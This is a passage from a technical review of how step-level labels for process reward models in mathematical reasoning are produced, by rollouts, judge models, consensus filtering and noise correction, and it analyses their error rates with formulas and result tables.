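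Ma and colleagues compare these figures with a fixed 16 rollouts, which they attribute to Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, but both used eight. Compared with eight, the method uses about one fewer rollout on each clear step and 12 more on each uncertain one. It may well give better soft labels for the same number of rollouts, but these figures don't show that it reduces the total. Its accuracy results are also hard to interpret, because Ma and colleagues write that their training examples come from MATH500 and GSM8K problems, and they report results on both test sets.

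### Two tests per solution

*SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the search with a PRM's guess. The PRM scores every step, and the step whose score drops most from the previous one is the suspected first error. Rollouts then test only that step and the one before it. If the earlier step passes and the suspected step fails, the method keeps the guess. If both pass or both fail, it corrects the label that the rollouts contradicted and keeps the other guessed labels.

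For a 0.5-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card, this method took two to three times less computation and time per solution than testing every step. It also took less of both than binary search, which suggests that binary search was less than three times as efficient as testing every step in this setting.

However, the guesses were often wrong. Even after three rounds of retraining, the PRM's labels disagreed with the rollouts on 51% to 55% of GSM8K solutions, depending on the model, and on 63% to 76% of solutions to MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. When a guess is several steps off, two tests can't find the real error, so the method uses fewer rollouts partly because it accepts unchecked labels. Precise guesses may not matter much for training the policy. When Chen and colleagues corrected random steps instead of suspected errors, accuracy on GSM8K fell by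 only 0.8 points for one model and 2.5 for another. The method still needs binary search to label the data for its first PRM.

### Labels from searching for solutions

Other methods obtain step labels as a by-product of solving problems. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) uses a PRM to guide a tree search for correct solutions. The PRM scores partial solutions, so the search can be directed without finishing every branch. The finished tree provides training data for both the policy and the PRM, and the process repeats with the improved models.

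A step counts as correct if some path through it reaches the right answer. Its label also reflects progress. Let vₖ be the value after step k, starting from v₀ = 0, and let mₖ be the smallest number of further steps that leads to the right answer in the tree. Then

vₖ = max(vₖ₋₁ + wₖ, 0), where wₖ = ± (1 − vₖ₋₁) / (mₖ + 1)

The sign is positive for a correct step and negative for a wrong one. In a correct four-step solution, the values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the third step is wrong, m stays at 2 and the value falls from 0.5 to 0.33. This label penalizes detours, unlike a plain rollout label, because a correct step adds less to the value when the answer is still far away.

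A tree also makes it possible to compare alternative steps. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) compares two possible next steps after the same prefix and labels the one with the higher value in the tree as preferred. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) pairs the highest- and lowest-valued candidates at each depth. Choosing these pairs requires less precise value estimates than scoring each step. A few rollouts can't establish whether a step's value is 0.6 or 0.7, but they can often distinguish the best candidate from the worst.

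*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a *process preference model*, a reward model that learns from pairs of better and worse steps instead of matching a numerical score for each step. The policy writes every step in words and as Python code, and running the code filters out steps that fail. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the project started with 747,000 problems, and after four rounds of retraining, a 7-billion-parameter policy solved 90.0% of MATH. That result also depends on code checking, repeated training of both models and a search at test time, so it doesn't show how much the preference pairs contributed. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, training on pairs gave a step accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 70.1% for soft labels.

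Tree search can also take a lot of computation to produce labels. *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (2024) used 500 search iterations per problem to build its preference data, with six candidate steps at each expansion. OmegaPRM's limit of 100 searches allows about 3,200 rollouts per problem, though it yields many more labeled solutions than a single binary search would.

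## Why do rollout labels misjudge flawed and sound steps?

A rollout label estimates the value of a prefix for one completer, so it can change when a different model continues the same step, even though the step's correctness depends only on the problem and the text up to that step. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that this conflict is built into the method. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in their *Lessons* paper, where they classify a model that predicts eventual success as a value model, not a PRM.

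*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. Later steps inherit the error, which makes their own correctness hard to define, so the paper labels prefixes instead. Let yₜ be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they don't. Then

yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ

because an error stays in the prefix once it is there. Value follows no such rule. It can fall on a correct step that leaves the completer with awkward algebra, and it can rise after a mistake if the next step makes the mistake easier to spot.

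Real completers make mistakes and sometimes correct errors in the text they are given, so value and correctness can differ. The two would coincide for a completer that did neither, because it would always succeed from a sound prefix and fail from any prefix with an error that affects the answer. Such a completer is hard to build, because a model that can finish hard problems can often also spot a wrong line in them.

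### How a flawed step passes

Rollout labels can mark a flawed step as sound because the completer may correct the mistake. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution factors 10101 into 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, though it is 13 × 37. A completer that rechecks the factors can still reach the right answer, 40. A PRM trained on rollout labels gave the false step 88.9 out of 100.

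A completer can also reach the right answer without acknowledging the mistake. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) calls a recovery unfaithful when the written reasoning doesn't support the right answer. The study used hand annotations of errors by three models on four datasets, and found that models recovered more often when the error was larger and when the earlier text contained evidence for the correct value. If completers behave the same way, rollout labels overrate steps with blatant mistakes the most. Conditions that made faithful recoveries more common made unfaithful ones rarer, and vice versa, so suppressing one kind may encourage the other.

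Guessing is a third way a flawed step can be labeled sound. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a completer that guesses at random succeeds in 25% of rollouts, so at least one of eight rollouts succeeds about 90% of the time, whatever the prefix contains.

The problem is worst for flawed solutions that end in the right answer, because the rest of the solution is itself a successful continuation of the flawed step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as noise that rollouts cannot handle effectively. In Zhang and colleagues' results, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in only about 19 of the 521 solutions of this kind in ProcessBench.

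### How a sound step fails

Some problems are too difficult for the completer. If it solves a problem only once in 100 attempts, a correct first step that barely improves those odds will usually get a hard label of 0, and the solution then counts as wrong from its first step.

A wrong reference answer has the same effect, since even a perfect completer would fail to match it. When Ding and colleagues added synthetic mathematics problems to their training data, their PRM got significantly worse. They suspect that many of the problems were unsolvable or had incorrect reference answers.

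False failures also accumulate over a solution. Suppose a rollout from any step of a sound ten-step solution has a 0.3 chance of reaching the correct answer. With eight rollouts per step, the chance that all eight fail is 6% for any given step, but 45% for at least one of the ten. A labeling method can therefore be right about most steps and still misplace the first error in many solutions.

### What more rollouts change

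If a rollout from a given prefix succeeds with probability p, the hard label from k rollouts is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this formula to two flawed steps and two sound ones. The percentages are the chances of a wrong label.

| Rollouts per step | Flawed, p = 0.02 | Flawed, p = 0.1 | Sound, p = 0.05 | Sound, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 34% | 81% | 24% |
| 8 | 15% | 57% | 66% | 6% |
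| 16 | 28% | 81% | 44% | 0.3% |
| 32 | 48% | 97% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 64 | 73% | 99.9% | 4% | under 0.1% |

Using more rollouts makes sound steps on hard problems less likely to be labeled as flawed, but it also gives the completer more chances to repair a flawed step. With enough rollouts, every step from which success is possible gets a label of 1, flawed or not.

Requiring more than one success passes fewer flawed steps but fails more sound ones. With eight rollouts, a two-success rule would cut the chance of passing a flawed step with p = 0.1 from 57% to 19%, but raise the chance of failing a sound step with p = 0.3 from 6% to 26%. Zhang and colleagues tested thresholds from one to seven successes out of eight on 3 million training examples. Their PRMs got worse at both choosing answers and finding errors as the threshold rose, so they recommend the any-success rule. In their data,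 failing sound steps apparently did more damage than passing flawed ones.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* found signs of the opposite problem, flawed steps labeled correct, in a dataset of 565,000 solutions to visual problems. The dataset uses 16 rollouts per step and labels a step wrong only if all of them fail, which is true of just 3.57% of its 3.17 million steps. The paper compared two subsets, each a quarter of the full size. The first held the solutions with the lowest success rates, and the second favored solutions with both passing and failing steps. Similar shares of their steps were labeled wrong (12.6% and 11.0%), but the average success rate was 0.60 in the first and 0.72 in the second. The second subset trained a better PRM. The paper attributes this to many flawed steps in the first subset that had passed on a few lucky rollouts.

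Soft labels avoid the choice of a threshold, but they have a sampling error of

√(p(1 − p) / k)

With eight rollouts, the standard error of a soft label is 0.18 when the step's true success rate p is 0.5, and 0.11 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. If one step has a true success rate of 0.6 and another 0.4, and each gets eight rollouts, the worse step gets the higher soft label about one time in seven.

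Even without sampling error, a soft label would still measure value rather than correctness. In the table, perfect estimates would rank the flawed step with p = 0.1 above the sound step with p = 0.05. Comparing each step's value with the previous step's helps if the flawed step lowered the value from 0.8 to 0.1 while the sound step left it at 0.05. But the difference between two soft labels has a larger sampling error than either label alone, and the comparison still misses a mistake that the completer always repairs.

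### How often the labels are wrong

Ding and colleagues compared hard labels with the expert labels in ProcessBench. Four completers each ran eight rollouts per step. Each completer also attempted every question 16 times from scratch, which showed how difficult the question was for that model.

Ding and colleagues report overall noise for two of the completers, 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the stronger of the two at mathematics. They count a rollout label as noisy if it differs from the expert label for the first error, even by one step. With 3,400 solutions, the sampling margin on each figure is under two percentage points. They used ProcessBench as a substitute for their own training data, which had no expert labels, and a dataset with easier problems could well have less noise.

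The stronger completer's labels were only slightly less noisy, but their errors fell in different places. For all four models, when the labels placed the first error too early, the question was usually one the completer rarely solved. When the Qwen model's labels placed it too late, the question tended to be one the model nearly always solved, which suggests that it was repairing mistakes. The Llama model's late placements were spread more evenly over easy and hard questions.

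On questions that a completer solved at least 75% of the time, the rollouts usually located the error closely but tended to place it slightly too late. Flawed solutions in which every step passed were also much rarer on these questions. Ding and colleagues conclude that labels are best when the completer's ability matches the problem's difficulty. A strong model can still solve a trivial problem after a flawed step, while a weak model may fail an olympiad problem even when every step so far is sound.

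Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels on a subset of PRM800K's test data. They used seven completers, all from the Qwen2.5 family. They don't state how many steps the subset contains, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6% | 67.4 |
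| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 54.9 |

These accuracies are far below the 86% that Math-Shepherd reports for 160 steps from GSM8K. They are also close to what giving every step the same label would achieve. That baseline could score up to about 60%, because the accuracy and F1 figures together imply that neither sound nor flawed steps made up more than about 60% of the subset.

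Larger completers did no better, and the 32-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model. The F1 column suggests why, if it measures how well the labels detect flawed steps. It presumably does, because Xie and colleagues' correction can only turn passing labels into failing ones, and it raised F1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 70.9, which would be impossible if F1 measured the detection of sound steps. On this reading, the flawed steps that the smallest completer correctly failed made up 40% of the subset, compared with 21% to 24% for the three general-purpose models at the bottom of the table. Those three offset most of this difference in overall accuracy by passing more of the sound steps.

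Xie and colleagues also report that the labels deviate significantly from the human ones regardless of the sampling budget, which fits the formula above.

### When value is the right quantity

Calling these labels wrong assumes they are meant to show correctness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines a step's quality as the value of its prefix. The paper notes that this matches how PRMs are used in generation or search, where they must score a partial solution before the rest is written. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) also scores steps by value, arguing that training on right-or-wrong labels often ignores how much each step matters to the outcome.

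This defense works well for search. In the museum problem, "the group has 14 people" is a correct step that contributes nothing to the answer. A search should prefer a step that works out the discounted price, and it needs a measure of value, not just correctness, to do so. A search can even reasonably continue from a flawed step if the policy is likely to repair it and the other branches look worse.

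Zhang and colleagues found this limit of correctness scores when they used their PRMs to guide a greedy search. At each step, the policy proposed eight candidates and the search kept the highest-scoring one. With their 72-billion-parameter PRM, this solved an average of 66.6% of problems across seven test sets. An ORM of the same size reached 66.5% by picking from eight complete solutions. They point out that the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer, and they think value models are better suited to search, but they didn't train one to test this.

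The defense also requires the completer to match the policy used in search. A stronger completer will overestimate the policy's chance of success from a flawed prefix, and a weaker one will underestimate it from a sound prefix, so the label will misstate value as well as correctness.

### How to combine the scores

Whether step scores measure value or correctness also affects how to combine them into one score for a solution. Multiplying makes sense for correctness scores but not for values, because values all estimate the chance of the same event, a right final answer. If the value stays at 0.8 through six steps, the chance of success is still 0.8, but the product is 0.26. Taking the minimum value is also questionable, because early values tend to be low.

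Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last step's score for PRMs trained on rollout labels, and the product or minimum of all the step scores for those trained on human or judge labels. They report that the last score did significantly better for several PRMs trained on rollout labels, but their detailed results are less clear. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven test sets, for four PRMs trained on rollout labels. The policies are Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

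| PRM | 7B policy: last | 7B: product | 7B: minimum | 72B policy: last | 72B: product | 72B: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (released model) | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd's data | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |

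The last score is the best of the three in only one of the eight comparisons. Much of its deficit comes from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, where it does worse than the product in all eight comparisons, once by 16 points. On the other six test sets, it has the best average in five of the eight comparisons, though two of those leads are under a tenth of a point. For the PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K, the last score is the worst of the three with both policies, as the theory predicts.

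The gaps are often small partly because the minimum score and the last score are frequently the same. For the released Math-Shepherd model and three others that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so a PRM that ranks solutions by that step's score functions as an ORM.

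## Can a judge model label steps, and does agreement with rollouts help?

An alternative to counting successful rollouts is to have a language model read the solution and mark the first step it finds wrong. The resulting *judge label* targets correctness directly, but it depends on how well the judge can do the mathematics.

### What the judge reads and writes

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, as their judge. Its prompt contains the problem and a solution with numbered paragraphs. The judge analyzes the paragraphs in order and recalculates where necessary. At the first error, it explains the mistake, skips the remaining paragraphs and concludes that the solution is incorrect. On the pen problem, a good judge would recompute 60 − 42 in the third step, get 18 and stop.

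This judge isn't given the reference answer, but others are. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, reused labels from a judge that received each question's correct answer and returned the first "bad" step. Its instructions counted a step as bad if it was false, off-topic, a dead end or hard to verify. Judge labels can therefore differ between datasets because of the prompt alone.

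*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) goes further and gives its judge a full reference solution. The judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also sees five worked examples of grading. For each step, it identifies the matching parts of the reference solution, explains its reasoning and then gives a label. It can match one step to several reference steps, because a solution may combine two calculations in one line. It labels every step, including those after the first error.

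### What a judge costs

Rizvi and colleagues compared their method with rollouts from every step on the same hardware. On MATH, rollouts used an average of 10,569 tokens and took 40.5 seconds, while the judge used 4,591 tokens and took 15.5 seconds. Rollouts therefore used 2.3 times as many tokens and took 2.6 times as long. Binary search reduces the number of rollouts by a similar factor, so it could remove most or all of the judge's advantage.

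A 72-billion-parameter judge needs roughly ten times as much computation per token as a 7-billion-parameter completer, but it can use less in total because it generates fewer tokens. Suppose a solution has ten equal steps and each step gets eight rollouts. The rollouts then total about 36 times the length of the solution, while the judge might write a critique twice as long as the solution. On these assumptions, the judge uses a little over half as much computation as the rollouts. With binary search, the small completer would use less than the judge. If the completer also had 72 billion parameters, labeling every step with rollouts would take 18 times as much computation as using the judge.

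### Missed errors and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues also report how well several models judge the solutions in ProcessBench. The table gives the two accuracies used to calculate the F1 score for each of two parts of the benchmark.

| Judge | MATH: errors located | MATH: flawless passed | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: flawless passed | Average F1, all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
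| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 46.3% | 93.1% | 36.6% | 90.9% | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.4% | 76.6% | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 78.1% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 83.5% | 95.1% | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

The judge that labeled Zhang and colleagues' data rarely rejects a flawless solution, but on Omni-MATH it misses or misplaces the first error in 63% of flawed ones. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, finds more errors but raises more false alarms, passing only 54.6% of flawless solutions on OlympiadBench. OpenAI's o1-mini does much better in both respects. These models date from 2024, and a current judge would probably make far fewer mistakes on these problems.

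A judge model can still make errors when it is given a reference solution. In one of Rizvi and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find the 100th digit after the decimal point of 6/7, which is 0.857142 repeating. The judge marked a step correct that gave the sixth digit as 0, although the sixth digit is 2 and the reference solution in its prompt included the repeating digits. In another case, the judge stopped after three steps of a five-step solution.

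Rizvi and colleagues compared both labeling methods with their own labels on 56 solutions from MATH and 30 from GSM8K. The judge and rollouts were almost equally accurate, at 76.2% and 76.4% on MATH and 87.5% and 87.3% on GSM8K, but they made different errors. When the judge called a step wrong, it was usually right, but it missed many flawed steps. Rollouts caught most flawed steps but also marked many sound ones wrong. The sample is small, but the rollout errors are what one would expect from a completer that often fails to finish MATH problems.

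A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the solution. If both learned the same false rule about dividing by a negative number, the judge will approve the step that applies it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the solvers, the completers and the judge were all Qwen models, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The judge's low scores on hard problems could reflect these shared mistakes or a general lack of ability. A direct test would compare how often a judge misses errors in solutions by its own model family and in equally difficult solutions by others.

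### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

Besides the PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's data and PRM800K, Zhang and colleagues trained two PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels from rollouts and the other with labels from the judge. All four PRMs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table adds the new results to the earlier ones and gives the F1 on each part of ProcessBench.

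| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | GSM8K F1 | MATH F1 | OlympiadBench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues' rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

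Judge labels worked better than rollout labels on average, but not on easy problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on rollout labels located 62.3% of first errors, compared with 44.0% for judge labels. On Omni-MATH, it located 12.1%, compared with 22.3% for judge labels. It also passed only 54.4% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, while the PRM trained on judge labels passed 95.4%. The rollout-trained PRM had probably learned to give low scores to correct steps on hard problems, because the completers often failed to reach the right answer from those steps.

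The last three PRMs rank in the opposite order on best-of-8 selection, and none of the four beats majority voting's 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that best-of-8 scoring also gives credit for picking right answers with flawed reasoning. The differences are small and come mostly from one test set, Minerva Math. Without it, the averages are 70.0% for rollout labels, 69.7% for judge labels and 69.6% for human labels.

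Only the rollout and judge labels on the 860,000 shared solutions can be compared fairly directly, and even there the labeling models differ. The judge always had 72 billion parameters, while each completer was the same size as the model that wrote the solution, either 7 or 72 billion. Part of the judge's advantage may therefore come from its size, although the completers had specialized training in mathematics. The comparison with human labels is even less direct, because the problems, the solver and the amount of data also differ.

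The PRM trained on judge labels also scored well below the judge, with an F1 of 46.5 compared with 61.2. One plausible reason is that the judge writes out its checks, while the PRM scores each step without writing anything.

### Keeping only the cases of agreement

*Consensus filtering* labels each solution with both methods and keeps it only if they agree on the first error or agree that there is none. The table shows five possible cases.

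| Case | True first error | Rollouts | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods find the mistake | Step 5 | Step 5 | Step 5 | Kept, label correct |
| A rollout repairs the mistake, as in the museum problem | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 5 | Dropped |
| The solution is sound, but the completer can't finish it from step 3 | None | Step 3 | None | Dropped |
| The solution is sound, and both methods pass it | None | None | None | Kept, label correct |
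| The rollouts repair the mistake, and the judge overlooks it | Step 5 | None | None | Kept, label wrong |

How well agreement filters out wrong labels depends on whether rollouts and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose that, on flawed ten-step solutions, rollouts find the true first error 50% of the time and the judge finds it 60% of the time, independently of each other. A wrong verdict either picks one of the nine other steps or finds no error, so there are ten possible wrong verdicts. If each method's mistakes are spread evenly over these ten, the two agree on the true error in 30% of cases and on a wrong verdict in 2%, so about 94% of the labels they agree on are correct. But if every mistake consists of finding no error, they agree on a wrong verdict in 20% of cases, and only 60% of the labels they agree on are correct, which is no better than using the judge alone.

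Rizvi and colleagues found that the two methods have opposite error patterns, which is good for filtering. They suggest combining the methods but did not test this. A strong completer works less well with a lenient judge, because it repairs mistakes that the judge may also overlook.

Zhang and colleagues kept about 40% of their 860,000 solutions after filtering. A PRM trained on these 350,000 solutions had an average F1 of 46.3, compared with 40.1 for a PRM trained on all the rollout labels and 46.5 for one trained on all the judge labels. Its best-of-8 accuracy was 65.7%, between those of the other two PRMs. Zhang and colleagues present this as a gain in data efficiency. Training did need less data, but labeling took more computation because every solution needed both rollouts and a judge, and the resulting PRM was no better than one trained on judge labels alone.

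In a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million rollout-labeled examples down to 1.5 million and trained PRMs on hard and soft labels. Before filtering, both kinds of label gave 65.4% on best-of-8 and an F1 of 40.2. After filtering, hard labels gave 67.2% and an F1 of 66.5, while soft labels gave 65.4% and an F1 of 49.3.

Hard labels plausibly work better because a label of 1 is probably right once the judge has confirmed a step, whereas the completer's later failures still lower a soft label. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels therefore blur the line between correct and incorrect steps. However, they used cross-entropy loss for hard labels and squared error for soft ones, which may account for some of the gap.

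The F1 of 66.5 is higher than the 56.5 from human labels and the judge's own 61.2, which suggests that agreement with rollouts can add something the judge lacks. Testing this would require a PRM trained on judge labels for the same 3 million examples. Without that comparison, the gain over unfiltered rollout labels could come mostly from the judge and the larger dataset.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence for the any-success rule also comes from the unfiltered 3 million examples. Requiring two successful rollouts instead of one left F1 at 40.2 and lowered best-of-8 accuracy from 65.5% to 65.3%. Requiring all eight to succeed lowered F1 to 29.5 and accuracy to 64.4%. A stricter rule might still do better after filtering, because the judge would already have removed many of the correct steps that the rule would mislabel as wrong.

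### Improving the judge instead

Rollouts may be unnecessary if the judge is reliable enough. In *AURORA*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) also used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, but they showed it the reference answer and ran it with three prompts. For each prompt, they sampled several judgments and took the majority verdict on each step. A step's label is the average of its three verdicts, so a step that passes under two of the three prompts gets 0.67.

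Tan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM averaged an F1 of 74.3 on ProcessBench. A PRM of the same size, released by Zhang and colleagues and trained on consensus-filtered labels, scored 73.5. Nearly all of the difference comes from GSM8K, since the two are within 0.1 points of each other on the three harder parts. On Tan and colleagues' own benchmark, which includes much longer solutions, their PRM scored 74.5 and Zhang and colleagues' scored 65.6.

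A judge without rollouts can apparently produce labels as useful as those from consensus filtering. But the comparison doesn't isolate the labeling method, because AURORA also drew its solutions from five different models and used different training problems. Its PRM can also take the reference answer as input, which was included in half of its training examples. Tan and colleagues report that it does better with the answer, so the ProcessBench comparison is fair only if the PRM was tested without the answer.

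Tan and colleagues found that averaging the verdicts gave better labels than taking a majority vote across prompts, which brought little improvement. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result on soft labels, because an average over judgments reflects uncertainty about whether a step is correct, while a soft rollout label also reflects how hard the rest of the problem is.

Reference solutions have not yet brought a similar improvement. When votes among 256 solutions per problem were weighted by PRM scores, Rizvi and colleagues' PRM gave 87.8% accuracy on GSM8K and 35.4% on MATH500, compared with 87.7% and 35.4% for Math-Shepherd's. On ProcessBench, their best PRM had an F1 of 27.1 on MATH and 23.9 on Omni-MATH. They emphasize that it was trained on only about 40,500 examples and passed a high share of flawless solutions. But it located just 16.0% of first errors on MATH and 14.0%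 on Omni-MATH. Their judge and PRMs were also much smaller than AURORA's judge, so these results are weak evidence of what a strong judge could do with a reference solution.

### What agreement removes

Filtering by agreement can remove long solutions along with wrong labels. If two methods have a 95% chance of agreeing on each step, independently of the other steps, they agree on every step of a five-step solution 77% of the time, but on every step of a 20-step solution only 36% of the time. Filtering also removes more solutions to hard problems, because both judges and completers are less reliable on them.

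Lee and colleagues trained PRMs that write a critique before giving a verdict. To get training examples, they had QwQ-32B write four critiques of each solution and kept only those whose verdicts matched the existing step labels up to the first error. For MMLU-Pro, a ten-choice test covering 14 subjects, the existing labels came from another judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so the filter required two judges to agree and used no rollouts.

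Filtering kept only 28.0% of the MMLU-Pro training solutions, and only 13.5% of those in engineering. It kept 51.1% when a critique had to match only the correctness of the final answer. Lee and colleagues measured the effect on solution length with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which lengths must change to turn one distribution into another. The distance between the training and test solutions rose from 0.20 before filtering to 3.08 after it. The PRM's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller in subjects with a larger distance (correlation −0.625).

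That correlation doesn't prove the lost solutions caused the weaker results, because a subject's difficulty could explain both. Two attempted remedies also seem to weaken the causal claim. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the data, which replaced about 60% of the step labels. They also tried a looser filter that no longer required the error locations to match. The table shows the results, with accuracy measured by best-of-16 selection.

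| Filter for critiques | Solutions kept | Length distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0% | 3.08 | 64.3% |
| With new labels from Gemini | 44.0% | 3.27 | 64.8% |
| Looser matching | 45.5% | 2.00 | 64.8% |

The looser filter closed a third of the length gap but raised accuracy by only half a point. It may also have admitted worse critiques, which would hide some of the benefit of the longer solutions.

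Filtering does not always have this effect. When Lee and colleagues filtered critiques by matching them against the human labels in PRM800K, the length distance to the ProcessBench solutions fell from 2.76 to 1.60. Zhang and colleagues' released 7-billion-parameter PRM, also trained on filtered data, still reached an F1 of 66.3 on Omni-MATH.

### Adding noise on purpose

Lee and colleagues also tested how much wrong labels matter by corrupting the human labels in PRM800K. They varied the share of examples affected and the probability of flipping each step's label within those examples. They then measured how well the PRMs recognized correct final answers on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. An ordinary PRM, which scores steps directly, got much worse as the noise increased, while a PRM that writes a critique before scoring declined less.

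However, random flips are a limited model of real labeling errors. If a judge keeps approving the same invalid argument, the PRM can learn that mistake, whereas random flips partly cancel out over many examples. The experiment may therefore understate the damage from a judge's systematic mistakes.

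## Can a reward model be trained well on noisy step labels, or on none?

Consensus filtering needs a capable judge and discards many solutions. Researchers have tried two other ways to deal with noisy labels. One keeps the rollout labels but adjusts them for the mistakes a completer is likely to make. The other drops step labels and trains only on whether the final answer is right.

### Adjusting labels for the completer's ability

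SCAN, the method of Ding and colleagues, relies on their finding that rollout labels are more accurate on problems the completer usually solves. They call the completer's success rate on a problem its *self-confidence*, and they use it both to choose solutions and to adjust labels:

1. A model attempts each of the 7,500 MATH training problems 64 or 128 times. The share of right answers is its self-confidence on that problem.
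2. On problems with high self-confidence, solutions with a right answer go into the dataset without any rollouts, and all their steps count as correct.
3. Solutions with a wrong answer to those problems get eight rollouts per step, starting from the first step, until all eight fail. That step counts as the first error.
4. Earlier steps get a label of 1, except for the two just before the error. Their label is the success rate of their rollouts divided by the self-confidence, with a maximum of 1.

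The correction changes only the labels, and the training loss is still cross-entropy. The labels just before the apparent error are softer because a completer can repair a mistake, which makes the error appear a step or two late. Dividing by self-confidence keeps a sound step from getting a low label just because the completer is weak. EpicPRM uses the same ratio, but only to decide whether a step passes.

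In the museum problem, step 5 is flawed, but the hard labels put the first error at step 6. Suppose the completer solves the problem 60% of the time from scratch, and each step's label is its success rate divided by 0.6, capped at 1. Step 1 then gets 1 instead of its soft label of 0.625. Step 4, with a success rate of 0.875, also gets 1. Step 5 gets 0.125 / 0.6 = 0.21 instead of its hard label of 1.

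Ding and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model both to write the solutions and to complete them, so the attempts used to measure self-confidence also supplied the training solutions. The first 101,000 solutions took 174 GPU-hours, and another 97,000 from two other models took 200 more. They report that their approach uses 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollout labeling.

### Discounting repairs, then relabeling

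Xie and colleagues start from hard labels on 128,000 solutions, with eight rollouts per step. A judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then checks each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If there is one, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the museum problem, the only successful rollout from step 5 corrected the discount mistake, so a good judge would change that step's label from 1 to 0. But if a rollout reaches the right answer by guessing or by silently ignoring the mistake, there is no explicit correction for the judge to find.

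The judge's correction cannot recover sound steps from which the completer failed to finish the solution. To recover them, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the corrected labels and use it to score every training step. If a score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. For example, a sound step with a label of 0 and a score of 0.8 would get a new label of 0.8. They then train a new PRM on the revised labels. They do this for three rounds, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

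Relabeling assumes that when a label and the first PRM's score disagree strongly, the label is more likely to be wrong than the score. That is reasonable if the wrong labels are scattered, because a network tends to learn the common pattern before the exceptions. But if the completer fails on a whole class of hard problems, the first PRM can learn to reject sound steps there, and relabeling will keep the wrong labels.

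The table compares PRMs built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Training labels | Solutions | Average ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 445,000 | 28.9 |
| SCAN, one completer | 101,000 | 56.8 |
| SCAN, three completers | 197,000 | 59.1 |
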